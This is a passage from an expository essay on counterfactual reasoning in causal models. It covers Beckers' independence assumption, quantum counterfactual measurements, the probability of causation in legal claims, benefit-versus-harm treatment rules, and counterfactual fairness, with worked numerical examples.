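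Galhotra and Halpern present this as an extension of Pearl's idea that mechanisms are autonomous. Halpern and Oliver Richardson had already shown that independence between the tables of different variables is equivalent to the independencies that a Bayesian network's graph implies. But this result does not cover independence between two rows of the same table, which determines the answer for Alice. Galhotra and Halpern consider independence between rows a reasonable assumption when all the causes of a variable are observable. It fails if a hidden factor affects the outcome under more than one treatment.

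Dawid, one of the best-known opponents of counterfactuals, had proposed much the same thing in passing. In his 2000 article attacking them, he also considers a model that includes everything relevant about a patient. He suggests treating the outcomes under different treatments as independent given those facts, which gives a way to calculate counterfactuals for such a model.

### Whether independence is more than another choice

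A defender of Pearl has several possible replies, and the easiest is to deny that the model is complete. Alice's model is surely incomplete, since no doctor could list everything that affects recovery. For some illnesses, repeated treatment could even prove this. If patients fall into the sturdy and frail groups, those who recovered once on the drug would recover on it again about 76% of the time instead of 70%, which would show that the model had left out a lasting factor that affects recovery.

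Completeness is more credible for things people have built. Beckers mentions computer programs and manufacturing processes, as do Galhotra and Halpern. Even then, someone has to decide what counts as part of the system, such as whether a language model includes the random numbers it uses.

The defender can also deny that there is a most fine-grained level of description. If every state of the dial divided into further states, there could be two ways of being at position 1, and the counterexample would fail. Beckers doubts that anyone can show this and thinks it unwise to base a whole theory of counterfactuals on it. That seems fair, but the counterexample also depends on an assumption about the world, and on the rule that any value of one variable can occur with any value of another. If W could be "2", "3" or "not applicable", with the last value reserved for position 1, the coarse model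 would be deterministic, and the only objection would be that W and Z are logically connected.

A more serious worry is that independence is itself a rule for picking a coupling. *Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) describes the actual and imagined worlds with a single probability distribution over both. The modeller specifies how much the two worlds have in common, anywhere from independence to synchronisation, where they match as closely as possible. On this view, Beckers has chosen one extreme, and structural causal models, which share every background factor between worlds, are built to favour the other.

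Beckers does have an argument for treating Alice's outcomes with and without the drug as independent once the listed causes are fixed. If the two outcomes were correlated, something about her would have to account for it. In a complete model, the listed causes already account for everything real that the outcomes could share, so any further correlation could only come from the mathematics. Beckers admits that the independence is also a mathematical device, since the outcome that did not happen isn't a real property of anything. Independence is assumed in order to make that outcome irrelevant.

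This is a better reason for assuming independence than convenience, and better than most analysts have for assuming rank preservation. But it justifies independence only after someone has justified the assumption that the model is complete. That assumption can be justified for a machine whose source of randomness is well understood. For Alice, the question of how her two outcomes are related is replaced by the question of whether the model leaves out anything about her, which is also unanswered but which doctors can at least investigate.

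Beckers's definition also doesn't cover some models in which every variable is real. Suppose X is a whole number from 1 to 100, with each number equally likely, and both A and B copy it. If we record only whether X is above 40, A and B remain perfectly correlated even when we know that recorded value. The definition requires such correlations to disappear, so it doesn't cover this model. Beckers gives this example and leaves the case open.

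### Deterministic systems that nobody can predict

Pearl's procedure can also be impractical for a system that follows exact laws. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until they dominate the result. Two double pendulums released from almost the same position soon move very differently, and weather forecasts fail after a number of days for the same reason. Even if an equation exists, abduction would have to recover the background factors with impossible precision before prediction could use them.

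Much of social science may be like this. Take the question of what a particular person would have earned with two more years of education. For many people the extra years would have raised their income, but some founders of successful companies left university early and might have missed their chance by staying. Social scientists can't predict how individuals' lives will turn out, so they have little hope of predicting how those lives would have turned out with more education. They can still estimate the average effect of education on income.

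Chaos also gives some support to Beckers's rule in a deterministic world. In 2025, the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil discussed an example in which a person has to play Russian roulette with either a six-chamber or a seven-chamber gun, each holding one bullet. Suppose the person spins the six-chamber gun, fires it and dies. Gelman and Mikhaeil treat the two guns' outcomes as independent, whether the spins are truly random or merely unknown, so the probability that the person would have survived with the seven-chamber gun is 6/7.

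That seems right, because even if physics determined both spins, the result of one would tell us practically nothing about the other. But this independence doesn't extend to everything that affects a person's life. Chaos destroys the information in small details, but lasting traits such as health or talent affect both what happened and what would have happened. An analyst who relies on independence has to include those traits in the model, just as they would if the remaining chance were fundamental.

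### Quantum measurements

Deterministic equations are even harder to justify in quantum theory, which gives only probabilities for most measurement results. Adding hidden background factors doesn't easily remove the chance. In 1964 the physicist John Bell considered models of measurements on two distant particles in which each result depends only on the setting of its own device and on a hidden factor the particles share. He showed that if the experimenters choose the settings freely, no such model can reproduce all the correlations that quantum theory predicts. Bohmian mechanics, a deterministic theory, reproduces them, but only by making each result depend on the distant setting as well.

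*A Semantics for Counterfactuals in Quantum Causal Models* (Suresh, Frembs and Cavalcanti, 2023) extends Pearl's three steps to quantum systems and gives counterfactuals probabilities instead of requiring them to be true or false. Some physicists had concluded that questions about measurements nobody made have no answers, or as Asher Peres put it, "unperformed experiments have no results". The paper argues that a lawyer presumably could not use this view to have a malpractice suit dismissed as meaningless. In its version of Pearl's steps, abduction updates only the classical noise, so if an experiment has none, what happened in the actual run does not affect the counterfactual's probability.

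Banerjee, Laverick and Wiseman (2025), in *Counterfactual quantum measurements*, start from Lewis's account of counterfactuals instead of Pearl's. They imagine changing only the setting of a measuring device, which an experimenter is free to choose, so the imagined world breaks no physical law. They then keep every classical event that the changed setting could not have influenced, including results that the person asking doesn't know, and call these events fixtures.

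Their simplest example has two experimenters, Tara and Vlad. Each receives one of a pair of particles whose spins always come out opposite when measured along the same axis. Tara measures along the vertical axis and gets "up". Vlad measures along a diagonal halfway between "up" and "right". They are too far apart for either to influence the other, and Tara knows Vlad's setting but not his result. What is the probability that she would have got "right" if she had measured along the horizontal axis?

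Her own result tells her something about Vlad's. Since she got "up", quantum theory gives a probability of about 85% that he got the diagonal result pointing down and left, and 15% that he got the one pointing up and right. Her choice of axis could not have affected his result, so it stays the same in the imagined world. If he got "down and left", her chance of getting "right" would have been about 85%, and otherwise about 15%. The answer is

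0.854 × 0.854 + 0.146 × 0.146 = 0.75

Two quicker arguments both give 50%. One doesn't use the actual run. The other assumes that Tara's particle was already in the "up" state before she measured it, and starts the calculation from that state. The method of Suresh and colleagues also doesn't use the actual run here, because the experiment has no classical noise.

The general rule of Banerjee and colleagues has the same two stages. With f for the fixtures, e for the evidence, a′ for the imagined setting and c′ for the imagined result, it is

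Su(c′ | a′ ‖ e) = Σ_f P(c′ | a′, f) × P(f | e)

The double bar separates facts about the actual world from suppositions about the imagined one. The result is called a "supposability" instead of a probability because no experiment measures it directly. As in Pearl's method, evidence changes our beliefs about something both worlds share. Here the shared thing is an event in Vlad's laboratory, so we need not postulate a hidden property of Tara's particle.

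In this example, distance guarantees that Vlad's result is a fixture. A second paper with the same main title, Banerjee, Laverick and Wiseman's *Counterfactual quantum measurements* (2026), replaces distance with a causal graph that has separate arrows for quantum and classical information, so it can also handle experimenters who communicate. If Tara sends Vlad a signal and he changes his settings in response, his later results depend on what she did and no longer count as fixtures. The paper's example is a glowing atom whose light two observers monitor continuously. One of them counts photons and asks what a detector measuring the strength of the light's field would have recorded instead.

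Nobody can check the 75% by repeating Tara's run, because a new pair of particles would give Vlad a new result. The figure comes from choosing to hold his original result fixed, and both 75% and 50% are compatible with everything quantum theory predicts about actual measurements. The argument for 75% is that Vlad's result occurred and Tara's choice could not have changed it. If he later told her that he had got "down and left", her answer would rise to about 85%.

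## Using the answer in a verdict, a treatment decision or a fairness test

### A claim that needs more than 50%

Suppose the percentages from Alice's trial describe an illness instead of a recovery. Among people who work with a certain solvent, 70% develop the illness, compared with 40% of similar people who don't. A worker who handled the solvent and fell ill sues the employer. Civil courts decide on the balance of probabilities, also called the "51% rule" in *Causality and Association* (2007). The worker therefore has to show a more than 50% chance that the solvent caused the illness, and that chance is the probability of necessity.

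Under monotonicity, meaning here that the solvent never protects anyone from the illness, the probability is 43% and the claim fails, but if each person's outcomes with and without the solvent are independent, the probability is 60% and the claim succeeds.

The verdict depends on h, which is now the share of people whom the solvent protects. The probability that the solvent caused the worker's illness is (0.30 + h)/0.70, which exceeds 50% when h is above 0.05. The worker's lawyers therefore have a reason to argue that the solvent protects more than 5% of people. In the overall rates, each person the solvent protects cancels out one it makes ill, so the more people it protects, the more illnesses it must also have caused to produce the same rates.

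Experts and courts often apply a simpler test by asking whether the exposure at least doubles the risk. Suppose 100 in every 1,000 people fall ill without an exposure and 250 with it. The exposure adds 150 cases, which is 60% of the 250. In general, this share is 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the ratio of the two risks. The share exceeds 50% when RR exceeds 2, but for the solvent RR is only 1.75.

The test counts only the added cases as caused by the exposure, which is correct under monotonicity. Otherwise, the exposure caused more cases and prevented some others, so 1 − 1/RR is only the lower bound on the probability of causation. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017) point out in *The Probability of Causation* that a doubled risk is therefore enough to put this probability above 50%, but a smaller increase does not show that it is below 50%.

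Some courts have nevertheless treated doubling as a requirement. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* lists a 2001 US decision, Pozefsky v. Baxter Healthcare, which held that epidemiological evidence is sufficient only if the relative risk is above two. One can defend this as a rule about the burden of proof, since it resolves every doubt about h in the defendant's favour. But that is a legal choice, and an expert who simply testifies that the probability is 43% is making that choice for the court.

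Even a doubled risk is enough only if the claimant resembles the people in the study. Someone who takes an aspirin may have an unusually bad headache, so we can't assume that their prospects match those of trial participants. Measured characteristics can also change the answer. In an invented example from Dawid and colleagues, an outcome is exactly twice as common with an exposure as without it, which puts the probability of causation between 50% and 100%. The population consists of two equal groups, and the exposure raises the outcome rate from 12% to 60% in the first and lowers it from 24% to 12% in the second. The probability is at least 80% for a claimant from the first group, but could be anything from 0% to 100% for one from the second.

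Data on how an exposure works can also narrow the range, though this mostly helps the defendant. In another of their examples, measuring an intermediate step through which the whole effect passes narrows the range from 60% to 100% down to 60% to 76%. They report that such data can lower the upper bound but can't raise the lower one unless someone also measures that step in the claimant.

The court also has to understand the figure as the expert does. Causes don't divide cases between them, although *Causality and Association* says a relative risk above 2 apparently shows that the exposure caused more than half of the cases and other causes less than half. If a man with lung cancer smoked for twenty years while living beside a busy road, both the smoking and the air pollution may have been necessary for the cancer to develop, so their probabilities of causation can add up to more than 100%.

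If the law required certainty, the choice of equation would not matter, because only a risk of 100% with the exposure and 0% without it would be enough, and those two rates alone give the answer. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, interpret US malpractice law in roughly this way. A court deciding on the balance of probabilities needs more from an expert than the relative risk. It could ask for the full range of possible values for the probability, allowing for sampling error, and for evidence on whether the exposure protects anyone and how the people in the study came to be exposed. The answers may still not decide the case, and Dawid and colleagues express sympathy for a judge who learns only that the probability lies between 0.4 and 0.8.

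### Treating by benefit and harm

A doctor has to decide on a treatment before anyone knows the outcome. Mueller and Pearl propose that the doctor consider how likely a drug is to save this patient and how likely it is to kill them. In their hypothetical example, a drug saves 28% of women and kills none, but saves 49% of men and kills 21%. They conclude that a woman should not hesitate to take it, while a man faces a real decision.

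Dawid and Senn reply in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* that the doctor needs only the two survival rates from the trial, 49% with the drug and 21% without it. If the doctor knows nothing else about the men, treating all of them gives 49% survival, and no other rule does better.

Benefit minus harm equals the average effect, so a rule that weights them equally leads to the same decision as Dawid and Senn's and doesn't need the two shares separately. As an example of an unequal weighting, they consider a doctor who treats only if the probability of benefit is more than three times the probability of harm. For men, 0.49 is less than 3 × 0.21 = 0.63, so the doctor withholds the drug. Dawid and Senn call the approach dangerous because 210 of every 1,000 men then survive instead of 490. With a factor of two, though, the doctor would treat the men.

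The same disagreement can arise in choosing between two drugs. Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients with some disease survive untreated, and that everyone accepts these figures:

| Per 100 patients | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by the drug | 20 | 50 |
| Killed by the drug | 0 | 20 |
| Total survivors | 60 | 70 |
| Saved minus killed | 20 | 30 |
| Saved minus three times killed | 20 | −10 |

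Drug B has the higher expected survival. But anyone who considers a death caused by treatment more than one and a half times as bad as a death that treatment could have prevented will choose drug A, and accept ten more deaths per 100 patients. More data could not resolve this disagreement, because both sides accept the same numbers. They disagree about whether causing a harm is worse than withholding an equal benefit.

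Many people think that harming someone is worse than failing to benefit them. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) give the example of Alice, who could give Bob golf clubs but doesn't. Most people would say that she failed to benefit him, not that she harmed him. In medicine, the principle "first, do no harm" seems to support the same distinction. But as Sarvet and Stensrud note, withholding a drug from a patient it would kill saves one life, and so does giving it to a patient it would save. To value the first more, one has to treat giving the drug as an action and withholding it as the default. If the drug is already standard care, withholding it could equally count as the harmful act.

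Sarvet and Stensrud also object that nobody can check afterwards whether a policy of avoiding such harm has worked. Health officials can count deaths, but they can't count how many of those patients would have lived without the drug.

### Whether such preferences are consistent

Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil argue that weighting harm more heavily can produce absurd advice. In their Russian roulette example, a rule that gives half as much credit for surviving thanks to the seven-chamber gun recommends the six-chamber gun, which is more likely to kill. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, respond by applying the same numbers to a judge choosing between release and cash bail. In their example, 6 in 7 defendants avoid rearrest with bail and 5 in 6 with release. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest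 in 14% of cases and causes one in 12%. A judge more troubled by the harm the state causes than by the crimes it fails to prevent could reasonably choose release.

They also prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, provided they concern full sets of potential outcomes and not only what actually happens. This answers the objection that the preferences are incoherent, but it doesn't show that anyone should have them, or which coupling to use. The 12% figure assumes independence. If bail never caused a rearrest, it would prevent a rearrest in about 2% of cases, and the same judge would choose bail.

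Comparing treatments two at a time causes another problem. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, invent three options for latent tuberculosis:

| Option | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis | 1/2 recover, with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop less resistant tuberculosis | 1/6 recover, without side effects |

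At least half of patients would do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two thirds would do better with no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who always switches to the option that helps at least as many patients as it harms would therefore cycle through all three. These inequalities hold for every coupling, so a better equation would not remove the cycle. The trouble is that counting winners and losers ignores how much each person wins or loses. Koch and colleagues accept that pairwise comparisons can be circular, but their own ranking, over full sets of potential outcomes, is not.

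### When a range is enough

A doctor who gives harm extra weight doesn't always need to know its exact probability. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) returns to the trial with survival rates of 49% and 21%, but combines it with a different invented survey. The doctor again requires benefit to be more than three times as likely as harm. The probability of benefit is 28 percentage points higher than the probability of harm, so harm must be below 14%.

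| Data and assumption | Probability of harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Trial only | 0% to 21% | Undecided |
| Trial and survey | 0% to 16% | Undecided |
| Both, and the drug never lowers anyone's chance of recovery | 0% to 11.5% | Treat |
| Both, and the drug never prevents a recovery | 0% | Treat |

The third assumption is weaker than ordinary monotonicity because it allows for bad luck. A patient with a 50% chance of recovery without the drug and a 60% chance with it might still fail to recover on the drug when they would have recovered without it. Under this assumption, the doctor can decide to treat without knowing the exact probability of harm.

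But allowing for chance changes what "harm" means. Suppose a useless drug leaves every patient with the same 50% chance of recovery. If the outcomes with and without it are independent, then 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of patients fail to recover on the drug but would have recovered without it. Few people would say that the drug harmed a quarter of its users. Watson and Beckers recognise that this kind of harm includes ordinary chance variation, and say that a weight chosen for fixed response types is too strict here. Dawid and Senn's rule avoids this problem because the useless drug's average effect is zero.

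In Mueller and Pearl's example, the doctor can do better than either rule by asking the men what they want. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, point out that the doctor can tell whom to treat from the men's choices, because in these data no man would survive on the option he rejects. If each man gets what he prefers, 70% survive, compared with 49% if all of them take the drug. Mueller and Pearl get the same 70% by imagining a marker that identifies the men whom the drug would kill, and a man's preference is such a marker.

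Sarvet and Stensrud also prove, more generally, that whenever the combined data from a trial and a survey show that a drug must harm somebody, the same data show that its average effect is harmful either among people who would choose it or among those who would refuse it. An analyst can therefore detect the harm without using response types. This removes much of the practical disagreement, although the two sides may still choose differently when the data don't determine how much harm there is.

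The result requires the trial and the survey to cover the same kind of people. Dawid and Senn doubt that this happens in practice, and cite an arthritis study called TARGET. Its two parts had nearly identical protocols, and each compared the drug lumiracoxib with a different alternative. Yet the patients in the two parts differed from the start, and so did the outcomes of those who took lumiracoxib. A survey and a trial are likely to differ more than these two parts did.

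### Fairness to an individual

In 2017 Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus, Chris Russell and Ricardo Silva proposed a test called counterfactual fairness. A decision about a person passes if its probability would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group, such as another race or sex. With A for the group, S for the other facts known about the person and D for the decision, the condition is

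P(D_a = d | A = a, S = s) = P(D_a′ = d | A = a, S = s)

for every possible decision d and every other group a′. The right-hand side combines facts about the actual person with a decision about the same person in another group, so it is on the top rung. De Lara notes that counterfactuals make it possible to define fairness for individuals, which is the only level with a basis in French law.

Suppose a college admits applicants on a test score S. Applicants belong to group 0 or group 1, and the college uses this model:

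A = U_A

S = 50 + 10A + U_S

U_S is independent of the group and is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The college attributes the 10-point gap to unequal schooling, so it subtracts 10 from the scores of group 1 and admits everyone whose adjusted score is above 55. One applicant from group 1 scores 66, which is adjusted to 56, and is admitted.

For this applicant U_S = 6. In group 0, the applicant would have scored 50 + 6 = 56 with no adjustment, and would also have got in. Under this model, every applicant would get the same decision in either group, because the adjusted score is always 50 + U_S, so the college's decisions are counterfactually fair.

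Now replace the second line with

S = 60 + U_S if A = 1, and 50 − U_S if A = 0

Each group has the same distribution of scores as before, because the bell curve is symmetric. But in group 0, this applicant would have scored 50 − 6 = 44 and been turned down, so the same decision fails the test. If a person's scores in the two groups were instead independent, the applicant would have had a 31% chance of admission in group 0, and the decision would fail again. The college admits 31% of each group under all three models, so admission statistics can't show which model is right.

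The rival models could hold in practice. If one group's schools reward outspoken pupils and the other's punish them, outspokenness could raise an applicant's score in one group and lower it in the other. If the schools reward unrelated talents, the scores an applicant would get in each group could be close to independent. An auditor who reports that the college's rule is fair has assumed that applicants would keep their rank if they changed groups.

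In a second paper in 2017, Russell, Kusner, Loftus and Silva addressed this dependence on the model by looking for decision rules that are approximately fair under several causal models at once. De Lara's method of choosing the coupling separately from the fitted data would let an auditor repeat the test under different couplings. A college could also base its decisions only on information that group membership doesn't affect. Such a rule passes the test whatever the functional form, as long as the causal graph correctly shows what group membership affects, but the college might have to ignore the test score.

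Auditors also need to specify what belonging to another group would mean. An employer can test whether changing the name on an application changes the decision by submitting both versions. That experiment doesn't show what the applicant's qualifications would have been after a lifetime in the other group, which is what the equation for S describes.

### How to report a counterfactual answer

Anyone who reports a counterfactual figure can show how much it depends on the equation. For example, a doctor might prescribe Alice's drug only if it helps more than three times as many patients as it harms.

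1. **Name the rung.** The recovery rates of 70% and 40% are on the middle rung, and the trial measured them. The shares of patients helped and harmed are on the top rung.
2. **Give the bounds.** The trial alone allows the drug to harm between 0% and 30% of patients and to help between 30% and 60%. The report should name the data behind the bounds and allow for sampling error.
3. **State the functional form and what it claims about individuals.** "We used a severity threshold" means little to most readers. "We assumed that the drug prevents nobody's recovery" is a claim that another doctor can dispute.
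4. **Give the ground for it.** This might be knowledge of how the drug works or repeated tests on the same patients. If the analyst chose the form because it was easy to compute, the report should say so.
5. **Show the answer under at least one rival form.** The rival should fit the same data, and somebody who knows the subject should find it believable. If the outcomes with and without the drug are independent, the drug helps 42% and harms 12%. In the model with the most harm, it helps 60% and harms 30%.
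6. **Say whether the decision changes.** The doctor would prescribe the drug if it harms nobody, and also under independence, since 42 is more than 3 × 12 = 36. In the model with the most harm, the doctor would not, since 60 is less than 90. The decision changes when the share harmed reaches 15%, so that is the figure to investigate. A doctor who gives harm and benefit equal weight would prescribe the drug under all three models, and needs only the two recovery rates.
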